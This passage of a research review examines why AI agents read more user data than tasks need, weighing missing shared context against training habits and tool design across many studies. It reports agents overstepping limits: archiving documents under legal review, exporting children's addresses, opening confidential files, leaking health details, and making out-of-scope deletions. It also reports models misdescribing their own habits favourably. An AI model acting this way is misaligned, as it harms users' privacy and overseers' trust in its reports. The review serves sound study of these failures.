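Records from agents working on people's real mail would be closer to the Lisbon case, but they couldn't rule out the rival explanations either. Even comparing short and long requests in these records wouldn't establish the cause, because people may write more when a task is complicated, and complicated tasks need more reading.

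## Experiments that change how much an agent is told

Complicated tasks tend to get longer requests, but an experiment can separate the two by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only the request. If missing context leads agents to read, they should explore more when they are told less. Most of these experiments use coding agents, which search a project's files much as an agent arranging a trip would search a mailbox. The results partly support this explanation, but other experiments show that agents often assume things they could have looked up.

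### Twelve versions of the same request

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave an agent five coding tasks and wrote twelve versions of the request for each. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software with tests that show whether a fix works. The agent used the model Kimi K3 and got no help from a person beyond the request. Smékal ran every version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, for a total of 2,700 runs.

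The full request had eight sections, including a "user story", which explains in ordinary prose what the user needs and why, and a list of acceptance scenarios, which are cases with the correct result for each. Seven other versions each left out one part of the full request, and two kept only a few sections. The remaining two were the raw output of a failing test and the solution itself.

In one task, a data library silently changed the type of some numbers when it rearranged a table. The full request had 600 tokens and included a short program that showed the fault. The shortest version had 129 tokens and kept only the title and the user story, which still included the requirement that the number types stay the same.

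The table gives the average effect of four of these cuts across the five tasks. A turn is one pass through the agent's loop. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, meaning that each has a 90% probability, under Smékal's statistical model, of containing the true average.

| What the request lost | Change in cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the title and user story | +29.7% (5.1% to 58.7%) | +16.4% (4.9% to 30.7%) |
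| Everything except the title, requirements and success criteria | +26.4% (−2.8% to 62.6%) | +16.0% (−0.6% to 35.3%) |
| The acceptance scenarios | +11.6% (−5.3% to 32.3%) | +7.0% (1.6% to 14.1%) |
| The success criteria | −5.4% (−12.7% to 2.4%) | −1.6% (−5.6% to 2.4%) |

Cutting the request down to the user story had no credible effect on how often the agent succeeded. It raised the cost of all five tasks, by 115% for the task with the number types and by between 13% and 24% for the other four. With so few tasks, the average change in cost is uncertain, and a 95% interval for it would just include zero.

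Costs also varied between repeated runs of the same version of a request, typically by a factor of 1.34, which is slightly more than the average effect of cutting the request. A user who tried a short and a long request once each would therefore learn very little from the difference in cost.

### Concrete cases and thinking effort

Smékal's results suggest that some kinds of detail save much more work than others. The acceptance scenarios and success criteria stated the same requirement, the scenarios as specific cases and the criteria as a general description of the result. The agent needed more turns without the scenarios, but leaving out the criteria made no measurable difference.

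The results for the raw test output support the same conclusion. The output had no explanation or structure, but it showed exactly what had gone wrong. At low thinking effort, it was the cheapest version on four of the five tasks, excluding the version that gave away the solution. Brevity can't explain this, because the raw output was longer than the full request on three of the tasks. On one task, though, the agent given the raw output found a working fix only 47% of the time at low effort, compared with 99% at higher effort.

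By analogy, telling an agent "the river hotel, and the same budget as last March" would probably save it more work than giving it a paragraph about how the user likes to travel.

Missing details mattered less when the model reasoned more. Without the acceptance scenarios, the agent took 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% more at maximum effort. Smékal suggests that at maximum effort the model reasons extensively whatever the request contains, so extra information changes little.

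This gives some support to the rival view that agents do a lot of work even when they have the context they need. Going from low to maximum effort raised the average cost of a run nearly fivefold, from about $0.12 to $0.56, while cutting the request to a user story raised it by less than a third.

### Why more turns may not mean more reading

Smékal measured turns and cost, but not how many files the agent opened. An agent may use a turn to open a file, edit one or run a test. A 16.4% rise in turns could therefore come with a larger or smaller rise in reading.

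Cost is an even weaker guide to how much an agent read. Text that the model wrote, including its reasoning, made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. An agent that received less information may have cost more because it reasoned more, without opening anything new.

The version that contained the solution cost only 5% to 19% as much as the full request. That version also told the agent that no investigation was necessary, so the saving may come partly from the instruction. This makes the result weaker evidence that an agent stops exploring once it has what it needs.

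By Keysar's standard, the experiment also can't separate missing common ground from missing information, because it changed what the agent knew.

### What real requests leave out

Smékal made the short requests by removing sections from long ones. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) instead started with 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an extra such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks gave so little information.

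This is good evidence that users leave things out, at least at the start. The researchers looked only at the first message, and the developers could add details later.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests and gave both versions to seven models. The agents couldn't ask for more information. Every model solved fewer tasks with the realistic versions, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Six of the seven also took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average, or about one extra step in a task of 50 or 60. Costs for those six rose by an average of 6.2%.

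Kim and colleagues conclude that agents explore more to make up for missing information, but not enough to recover the lost success. The figures support the claim about success better than the claim about exploration. Even if the agents noticed that information was missing, they did very little extra work to find it.

The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models:

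- **Desired behaviour.** When a request to fix a fault no longer said what the software should do instead, success fell by 8.0 points.
- **Motivation.** When a request for a new feature no longer said why the user wanted it, success fell by 3.4 points on average, although the drop was clear for only one model.
- **Other details of a fault.** Removing the steps that reproduce the fault, the details of the user's system and any extras lowered success by only 1.8 points in total, which could be chance.

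Putting a request into casual language had no consistent effect.

The pattern fits the distinction between facts, which are on record, and the user's intentions, which may not be. An agent can often reproduce a fault by running the software, but it may find nothing in the project's files about what the user would prefer. Kim and colleagues didn't check what the agents could have found in those files, so this explanation is an inference.

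It might also explain why the two experiments had such different results. Smékal's shortest request still said what the user wanted, and the agent took more turns but succeeded about as often. When Kim and colleagues left out the desired behaviour, the agents failed more often. But differences in the tasks and models could matter just as much. Smékal's agent solved nearly every run on four of the five tasks, while Kim and colleagues used harder tasks and didn't test the strongest models available.

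### When less detail helps

Filling a gap in a request doesn't always improve the result. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed single requirements from programming problems and asked ten models to solve them. This lowered the average success rate by 11.8 points on HumanEval, a set of short problems. On LiveCodeBench, which has longer problems from programming competitions, the rate fell by only 0.9 points.

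The longer problems repeat much of their information in examples, limits and notes on format, so a model could often work out the missing requirement from another part of the text. Similarly, leaving the dates out of the Lisbon request would do less harm if the user had mentioned the trade fair.

The small average change on LiveCodeBench is the net result of larger effects in both directions. For a typical model, removing a requirement turned about 39 correct solutions into wrong ones and 29 wrong solutions into correct ones.

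One problem was to find the shortest journey that visits every city on a map. The original text included a maximum length for each road and a warning about numbers too large for the program to handle. A model given both used an incorrect shortcut and got 14 instead of 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the maximum length, the model used the correct method. They think that details like this can lead a model to a familiar solution that doesn't fit the problem.

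These models wrote their answers in one go and had no files to search, so the study doesn't show how missing detail affects reading.

### Checks that agents skip

Agents also miss information that they could easily look up. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios, most of which took place on a simulated iPhone. In each scenario, the user made a simple request with an unstated requirement, which the agent could discover by checking the phone's settings or data but not by asking the user. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in only 48.3% of the scenarios.

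An agent could have searched thoroughly within the step limit, which was normally 50. Each scenario had three to five apps or settings with two to four actions each, so trying everything would have taken at most 20 actions. The instructions also stated that agents had to use actions to find out the current state of things.

In one scenario, a user wanted help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, although the lecture was playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings. One lookup would have revealed this, but agents didn't make it in 73% of scenarios of this type. In another scenario, a user asked an agent to archive old documents. Some were waiting for legal review, and 68% of agents archived them without checking their status.

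An agent that doesn't read enough can still share more information than it should. For example, when a user asked for a youth team's roster to send to a tournament organiser, agents exported every field, including the children's home addresses.

These percentages don't show how often agents skip checks in ordinary use. When generating the scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model make them harder until an agent failed. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models tested are also old now. But the failures still show that agents don't always read a record that would fill a gap in a request, even when they have a tool for reading it.

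*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from text-based games. Agents carried out tasks in a set of rooms and then took a quiz about what was there. GPT-5.1 answered 62.5% of the questions about where things were, but only 35.9% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent could learn only by trying to open it. The researchers describe agents' reluctance to explore as a main obstacle, although they didn't vary how much the agents were told.

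### Information that agents find but don't use

Reading doesn't help if the agent ignores what it finds. In 30 of the 60 failures that *AcCoRD* examined, the agent had already seen the information it needed but acted against it. This happened in 20 of the 30 failures on household tasks and 10 of the 30 on tasks in everyday apps.

Other agents failed because they hadn't looked for the information they needed. One had to delete a payment card from several apps, but it deleted the card from only one and assumed that no others had stored it. More reading would have prevented that mistake, but it wouldn't have helped an agent that had already seen where the card was stored.

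The researchers tried to fix both problems with new instructions and a second agent. They instructed the main agent to survey everything before starting and to inspect the relevant content instead of guessing. Before each change, the second agent reviewed what the main agent had seen and looked up any missing facts. On the app tasks, the two measures together raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 63.7% to 78.0% at normal difficulty and from 42.0% to 62.6% on harder tasks. Most of the gain came from the instructions, which alone raised the rates to 72.0% and 60.4%. The full system also read more, averaging 40.2 lookups by the tenth change in a normal task, compared with 24.3 for the original agent.

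The original agent therefore seems to have read too little for many of these tasks, but the timing of the reading also mattered. When the researchers instructed the main agent only to survey everything first, its success rate on normal tasks fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%. When they instructed it only to inspect the relevant content, the rate rose to 69.6%.

For the Lisbon trip, this favours looking up the usual hotel just before booking over reading the whole mailbox at the start. The agent would know what it was looking for and have less reason to open the clinic's letter.

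### How often models ask or assume

Unlike Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's agents, those in *AgentHabit* could ask the user questions. *AgentHabit* gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and ran each task three times. A second language model played the user, with private information it could use to answer questions. The agents could also search the web and run code, but they had no mailbox or files to read.

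| Models | What they tended to do when information was missing |
|---|---|
| Larger GPT and Claude models | Carry on, but tell the user what they had assumed |
| Qwen and Google's models | Often carry on without mentioning the assumption |

An assumption that an agent doesn't state can cost the user money. For example, a user without a car might book accommodation based on an agent's travel plan and only then discover that the plan requires driving.

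The researchers also compared what 14 of the models did with what they reported doing. On average, the models stated their assumptions in 35.5% of the runs where information was missing. They asked questions both before and after their first substantial answer in 15.9% of runs. That figure excludes runs in which they asked at only one of those stages, so the overall rate of asking may have been higher.

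The same models described their behavior much more favorably in a questionnaire. In 62.1% of their answers they said they usually state their assumptions, and in 91.4% they said they usually ask at both stages. A model's own description is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will ask.

Each model's habits were fairly stable across tasks, so how an agent responds to missing information depends partly on which model the user chose. Instructions didn't easily change these habits. When the researchers told Gemma 4 31B to handle missing information in the way it used least, that behaviour rose from 1.6% of runs to only 11.6%. The same kind of instruction had no effect on a smaller Gemma model.

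Qwen models searched the web more often than GPT models but were also more likely to leave their assumptions unstated, so a model that looks up a lot of information may still guess important details.

### Which links the experiments support

Of the four links in the explanation, the experiments most clearly support the claim that users leave things out. Kim and colleagues collected requests from real developers, and most of the requests contained little more than the problem.

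There is also good evidence that agents often lack the information a request leaves out. Omitting the desired behaviour lowered their success by 8 points, which wouldn't have happened if they had already known it or found it some other way. But Akli and colleagues' longer problems show that the rest of a request can sometimes supply what one part leaves out.

The claim that agents read instead of asking or guessing has much weaker support. Agents did more work when coding requests contained less information, but the increase ranged from very small to moderate, and the researchers didn't measure how much of it was reading. Those agents also had no way to ask. In *AgentHabit* the agents could ask, but had no private records to read. An experiment would have to let an agent read, ask or guess to show which it prefers.

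These experiments don't test the last step of the argument, that agents read more than the task needs. The task could have required an extra turn, so researchers need to compare what an agent opened against what it needed to open.

The results suggest when an agent is likely to read, guess or ask. It seems most likely to read when it can see that the work isn't finished. A coding agent, for example, can run the software and see it fail, which gives it a reason to keep looking. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, the wrong action usually went through without an error. Guessing is more likely there because the agent has a plausible way to finish and no sign that it should stop. Asking depends on whether anyone is available to answer and on the model's tendencies. The experiments differ in many other ways, so these are hypotheses to test.

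On this view, the same agent could handle the dates and the hotel in the Lisbon request differently. Two Lisbon entries in the calendar would show it that the dates were unclear, so it might read forty of the user's emails to find the right trip. But a booking site will accept a booking at any hotel with a free room, at any price the card can cover. That would not show the agent that the choice of hotel was also unclear, so it might guess.

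## Audits of what agents open and what they needed

An audit can show whether an agent needed what it opened, which the experiments with shorter requests couldn't. Someone decides in advance what a task needs, then compares that with the record of the agent's tool calls. Researchers have done this for code and personal data, and found plenty of over-reading, including some that missing common ground can't explain.

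### Recall and precision

Suppose the Lisbon trip needs four items: the calendar entry for the fair, one old hotel confirmation, the passport scan and the company's travel policy. The agent opens ten items, including the first three but not the travel policy. Recall is the share of the needed material that it read, and precision is the share of the material it read that it needed:

recall = needed items opened / all needed items = 3/4 = 0.75

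precision = needed items opened / all items opened = 3/10 = 0.30

An agent that opened everything the user owns would have a recall of 1 and a precision close to zero. An agent that opened only the calendar entry would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25.

Both numbers depend on whether the auditor counts threads or messages. If the hotel confirmation is in a thread of twelve messages, an agent that opens the thread has opened one needed thread, or one needed message and perhaps eleven unneeded ones. Precision also doesn't account for how private an item is, so opening an unneeded airline receipt lowers it as much as opening the clinic's letter does.

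### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to 1,136 coding tasks from 66 software projects. Each task is a real problem that developers have already fixed. The researchers chose hard tasks, which few agents had solved or whose fixes changed several distant parts of the code.

Experts started from the developers' fix and marked the code it depended on. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it try five times to write a fix. If at least one attempt passed the project's tests, a second expert removed anything redundant. If all five failed, two more experts marked the task independently, and the three agreed on a final version. Marking a task took about 40 minutes on average. The needed code came to about four files and 460 lines per task.

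The table shows five agents on 500 of these tasks. All used GPT-5, so they differed only in the software around the model.

| Agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 49.0% |
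| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 45.2% |

The simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, searches with basic commands. OpenHands found slightly more of the needed files, but 60% of the files it listed were unnecessary, compared with 29% for mini-SWE-agent. Both agents used the same model and received the same requests, so missing common ground can't explain the difference.

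The researchers based these scores on a list of code that each agent had to provide before submitting a fix, not on everything the agent opened. An agent that opened fifty files and listed four could still get a high precision. The researchers also told mini-SWE-agent to list the code it had used to create the fix, but told SWE-agent to list everything it had examined. Some of the gap in precision may come from that difference in wording.

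The researchers also compared four models within mini-SWE-agent and concluded that models consistently favour recall over precision. Their figures support this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Devstral 2, which had higher precision than recall for files, functions and lines. Reading more selectively may have lowered Gemini's success rate. It solved 36.4% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.0%.

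### Code that agents read and don't use

The researchers recorded what agents using the same four models inspected at each step. The share of needed code that an agent saw but left out of its final list was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 43% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. The household agents in *AcCoRD* also failed to use what they needed after finding it.

They also repeatedly reread code. On average, 71% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected at a step overlapped with code it had already seen, compared with 49% for GPT-5. Some of this rereading is sensible, because an agent may want to check a file it has just changed.

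That reason mostly doesn't apply to the experiments in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), which gave ten models the working files of a public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The files changed only if the agent changed them, and with open-ended instructions most runs wrote no files. Even so, the agents spent 27.3% of all their turns re-reading files. Missing common ground gives an agent a reason to open an unfamiliar file once, but little reason to open it again.

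### How much code an edit needs

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) separated finding the right place in the code from changing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right files in three different forms for each of 70 problems whose fixes changed at least two files.

| What the model received | Average length in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
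| The code that needed changing, with outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| The code that needed changing, with most of the rest deleted | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

Deleting most of the surrounding code didn't lower the number of fixes, and it may not have raised it either. When Sam-Bodden repeated the last condition with identical settings, the outcome changed for 6 of the 70 problems, so differences this small could be chance.

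In a separate test, a model answered 27 of 45 questions about how some code behaved when it had the code, but only 4 when it had a summary instead.

The experiment's main limitation is that the model got the right files in advance. The shorter versions also showed it roughly where to make the change, and it couldn't open other files or run tests. The results therefore show how little an agent needs once it knows where to look, but they don't measure how much it must read to find the right place.

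For the Lisbon trip, the agent may need only one line of one confirmation to book the hotel. It opens most of the forty emails before that, while working out which trip and which hotel the user means. Five years of common ground would make that earlier reading unnecessary, so this result is compatible with the common-ground explanation.

### Personal data outside the task

A coding agent that reads too much mostly wastes computing time. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang and colleagues looked for personal data that agents acquired without needing it. They wrote 1,182 cases with invented records in 16 fields, such as healthcare, finance and law. Before running any model, they defined each task's minimum scope, which is the data needed to complete it.

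Each case tests one of seven kinds of excess reading.

| What the agent opens without needing it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A file with an ordinary name | A staff list that mentions a doctor's medical leave | 217 |
| A file whose name suggests sensitive content | A list of passwords, during a task about blood glucose | 158 |
| The same document in another format | The spreadsheet behind a loan report, when the user named only the report | 145 |
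| Records from another period | A full history of vital signs, when the user wanted today's | 138 |
| Extra fields of a record | A patient's whole record, for two laboratory values | 218 |
| A file with a confidentiality warning | A judge's notes, during a review of a case file | 163 |
| Details that reveal something sensitive | Purchases of baby furniture, for a question about loyalty points | 143 |

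A case counted as over-reading if a tool returned even one item from a list of personal data outside the scope, so the rates are shares of cases, not of what the agent read. They ranged from 6.77% to 51.95% across ten models. The table shows seven of the models, including the five that Zhang and colleagues also tested with an instruction to protect private data.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with over-reading | With the privacy instruction |
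|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 6.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 9.98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 11.77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 16.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 36.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | Not tested |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-read in more cases. The rank correlation across the ten models was 0.818, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models in the same order. This doesn't show that over-reading helps agents finish. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but over-read in less than half as many cases. A weak model may also open little because it uses its tools badly, which would lower both measures.

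The privacy instruction reduced over-reading by 24% to 43%, so more than half of it remained for every model. Some of the reduction may have come from agents refusing tasks. The instruction was mainly about disclosure. It prohibited exposing sensitive data without authorisation, listed protected categories such as health records, and required the agent to refuse requests that would confirm such records for a named person. An agent could comply and still open the clinic's letter, as long as it didn't disclose the contents. An instruction about what to leave unopened might work better.

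Warnings on files didn't reliably stop agents either. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to check whether a clinical trial was following its rules. The model also opened an assessment labelled highly confidential and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw but had been talked out of it.

### Two laboratory values and a whole record

In one hospital case, the user asked for a patient's fasting blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. The agent, again Claude Sonnet 4, could have completed the task without seeing anything else:

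1. A search tool could show it the names of all the fields in the patient's record, without their contents.
2. The agent could then ask the database for the two fields it needed. This request returned a glucose value of 7.2 and an HbA1c of 8.5%, and nothing more.
3. The same database tool also accepted an asterisk, meaning "every field".

The agent used the asterisk, so it received the patient's national identity number and home address along with the laboratory values. Its recall was 1, but its precision was at most 0.5 because at least two of the fields it received were unnecessary.

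The agent's answer contained only the two laboratory values. When the researchers then switched off its tools and asked a follow-up question, the agent revealed the identity number.

Missing common ground doesn't explain this well. The user had named both values, the agent could look up the field names, and the narrow request was no harder to make than the broad one. An assistant who had worked with this doctor for years would have known nothing else that the task required. Every task in *PrivacyPeek* could be completed by a narrow path, so missing context can't have made all of this over-reading necessary.

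One could reply that the agent lacked a different piece of common ground, namely that the doctor expected it to leave the identity number alone. If so, stating that expectation should solve the problem. The privacy instruction came close to stating it, and most of the over-reading continued. But the instruction dealt mainly with disclosure, so this result doesn't completely refute the reply.

The argument is also weaker when an agent has to search for the right source. In a case at a bank, the user asked about the status of Sarah Kim's loan application. The agent's text search also reached a pool of other applicants and revealed that one had an unclear immigration status. A narrower search was possible, but the agent may not have known which search would return only Kim's file. A colleague who knew how the bank stored its applications could have gone straight to it.

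### Where the excess data enters

Tools sometimes return much more data than the agent asked for. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) traced personal data through four stages of a task: the user's instruction, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's response and the agent's final output. Its 62 scenarios involve a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can use her email, calendar, contacts and files.

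In one scenario, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The tools return the manager's contact details, but also fertility appointments from Emma's calendar and emails about IVF.

The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 82% and 94% of scenarios involved at least one inappropriate flow of data along the way, while the final output leaked something in only 24% to 40%. Most of the inappropriate flows arose in Emma's instructions and the tools' responses, and a smaller share came from the agent asking a tool for too much.

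This supports the view that tools cause much of the problem. It is also consistent with the hospital case, where the database returned extra fields only when the agent requested them. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure the agent's own choices, while Ngong and colleagues also counted data that arrived without the agent choosing it.

Emma's instructions had the opposite problem to the Lisbon request, because they sometimes included more private information than the assistant needed. A longer request can therefore reduce what the agent has to look up and still give it too much. But the researchers wrote Emma's instructions themselves, so we can't use them to estimate how often real users overshare. The researchers also placed sensitive data where a careless agent would come across it. The rate of inappropriate flows also depends on how they are judged. For GPT-4.1, a language model found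 them in 92% of scenarios, and a keyword search found them in 61%.

### Evidence for the rival explanations

There is evidence that training can encourage unnecessary tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied models that could use tools while solving maths problems. When training rewarded only correct final answers, turns with tool calls grew by as much as 65%. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, these turns fell by 66.7% for a smaller model and 60.7% for a larger one, without a loss of accuracy.

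Users' context was the same in both kinds of training, so common ground can't explain that fall. A similar penalty for opening unneeded files seems worth testing, though it may not change how agents read private files in the same way as it changes how they solve maths problems.

OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* says that GPT-5 tries to be thorough by default when it gathers context, and recommends giving it a limited number of tool calls.

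Models also over-search on general-knowledge questions, where a shared history with the user would rarely help. Xie and colleagues found an average of 0.620 searches per question, about 70% more than the 0.364 needed to reach a correct answer. This calculation assumes that a model should stop as soon as it has the right answer, but the model can't be certain that the answer is right, so some of the extra searches were probably reasonable checks.

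Other results fit the common-ground explanation better. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, with and without a statement of what the user had agreed to. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% with the statement to 17.1% without it.

Here, missing information about the user's wishes clearly mattered. But the out-of-scope actions included deleting and changing files as well as reading sensitive ones, so the result doesn't concern reading alone. The rate also depended heavily on the surrounding software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had the lowest rates.

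Kozachek and Srivastava's results are harder to classify. Agents read the records in 96.9% of runs with open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", but in only 50.0% of runs when told to write a short summary of the files, so half the time they summarised records they hadn't read. Vaguer instructions went with more reading, but the open-ended ones had no hidden meaning to discover, because the user had no particular task in mind. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

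Missing common ground best explains what agents read while they work out what the user means or where a record is. Training, default habits and badly designed tools better explain extra fields, repeated reading and searches that continue after the agent has found the answer. The audits don't show how much each cause contributes, because none of them tested agents on the same private records with and without the user's background knowledge. Such a test would also need to separate the causes within a single task, because an agent might open the calendar when it doesn't know which trip the user means, and then load the whole year out of habit.

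### Who decides what a task needs

Every figure for over-reading depends on somebody's judgement of what the agent needed, and the auditors had advantages that the agents lacked. In *ContextBench*, experts marked the needed code by working backwards from a known fix. An agent has to rule out wrong explanations first, and the code it reads to do so lowers its precision. The researchers themselves say that low precision isn't a strict penalty, since other code may also help. Using a different fix would change little, since the marked code overlapped by about 95% on average for 82 tasks with more than one valid fix.

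*PrivacyPeek* uses a stricter rule, which excludes anything that merely confirms an answer. Under that rule, one old booking confirmation is enough to identify the Lisbon hotel. But one stay doesn't establish that the hotel is the user's usual one, and an auditor who requires several stays might count five confirmations as needed. A careful human assistant would probably check more than one, and few employers would object.

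The legal principle of data minimisation doesn't settle such cases. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe it as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. A request like "Sort out my Lisbon trip" barely states a purpose. They also note that agents often have wider permissions than any single task requires, so access rights may not show how much an agent should read either.

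For real workplaces, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person in charge of a workflow set the limits with a privacy reviewer or another expert, and that the agent have no say in them. That could work for a hospital that looks up laboratory values every day. A person with a private mailbox has no privacy reviewer and would have to list what the trip requires before the agent started.

In these audits of personal data, the auditors also could not ask the people concerned which reading they minded, because those people were fictional. Real users might accept some of the reading that the auditors counted as excessive and object to some that the auditors allowed.

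### Newer models

The newest models in *PrivacyPeek* are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models in *ContextBench* and *AgentSCOPE* are about as old. Developers have released several stronger models since, so the rates may no longer apply.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 936 tasks. The agents disclosed protected data to the wrong people in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. In one example, GPT-6 Astra included details from a candidate's background check in a recruiter's update to a hiring manager.

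These rates are high partly because the researchers rewrote the tasks to make leaks more likely. The rates also don't measure over-reading, because Guo and colleagues put the protected data in documents the agent would naturally open for the task. Even an agent that opened only what it needed would have seen the data.

The older results give conflicting hints about whether over-reading is rising or falling. Across the ten models in *PrivacyPeek*, more capable models over-read more. But GPT-5.1 over-read less than GPT-4.1 (20.56% compared with 27.75%) and completed slightly more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a slightly lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4, though it completed fewer tasks and the difference in over-reading could be chance.

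## Trials of written instructions, memory and better search

Researchers have tried to make up for missing context by giving agents written instructions, notes from earlier tasks, a model of the user or a better search tool. If missing common ground makes agents read widely, these remedies should improve their results and reduce how much they read. Each remedy also requires somebody to collect the information first.

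### Context files

Many software projects contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project and instructs coding agents. It resembles the handover notes an assistant might leave for a successor.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no context file, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents attempted each task without a context file and with one that a model had generated after exploring the project. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file.

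| Context file | Change in success rate | Change in steps per task | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, 300 tasks | −0.5% | +2.45 | +20% |
| Written by a model, 138 tasks | −2% | +3.92 | +23% |
| Written by developers, 138 tasks | +2.4% | +3.34 | Up to +19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model's.

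The agents did follow the files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files than agents without a context file. The developers may have wanted some of that work, but more background can lead an agent to do more work and read more if it includes more things to check. A standing rule to consult the travel policy before every booking would have the same effect on the Lisbon trip.

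Most of the context files also gave an overview of the project, which should have helped agents navigate it. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and found that the context files didn't meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. They increased it for GPT-5.1 mini, partly because the model searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context window.

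*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the opposite effect on efficiency. With a context file, the median time per task fell by 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17%. The amount of text that went into the model, which better reflects how much it read, fell by 10% on average, but the median hardly changed. The file therefore probably saved a lot of reading in a few long runs and little in a typical one.

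### A comparison of two agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with no context file, with the whole file from the start, and with a set of topic pages the agent could open when needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each in every condition, for a total of 288 runs.

Claude Code succeeded in 53% to 56% of runs and Codex in 53% to 59%, and Codex did best with no file. Khatri estimates that any effect on success is smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These bounds are uncertain because, by Khatri's own calculation, an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 30 points 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

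Codex made about 32 tool calls per task in every condition. Claude Code did change its behaviour on one project, whose file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. This is the kind of fact that an experienced colleague knows and a newcomer learns by losing time. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the topic pages. It finished about 24% sooner with either the file or the topic pages. Only five tasks came from this project, so the difference could be chance.

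Khatri also examined runs that had almost succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In 36 further runs on two of these tasks, supplying the file of project conventions never raised the success rate. But Khatri describes what was missing in one of the two tasks as an "exact behavioral specification", which sounds more like a detail of what the developers wanted than a skill, and the file wouldn't have contained that detail.

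### What a project file leaves out

A context file covers what stays the same across tasks, but short requests often leave out details specific to the current task. From a file about the user's travel habits, an agent could learn the usual hotel and who pays. It couldn't learn which of two Lisbon trips the user means today, or how much this trip may cost. The file would also still list the hotel by the river unless the user remembered to edit it after the noisy night. People who write such a file also overlook the same "unknown knowns" as people who write a request.

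A file written by a model is also limited to what the model finds in the project, so it can save a later agent some searching but can't supply an intention that nobody recorded.

The trials may also understate how much context files can help. For the 138 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each problem as a detailed description, with the expected behaviour and a specification. Agents given that much detail have less to gain from more background. A trial with requests as short as the Lisbon one might have different results.

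### Guidance tuned on practice problems

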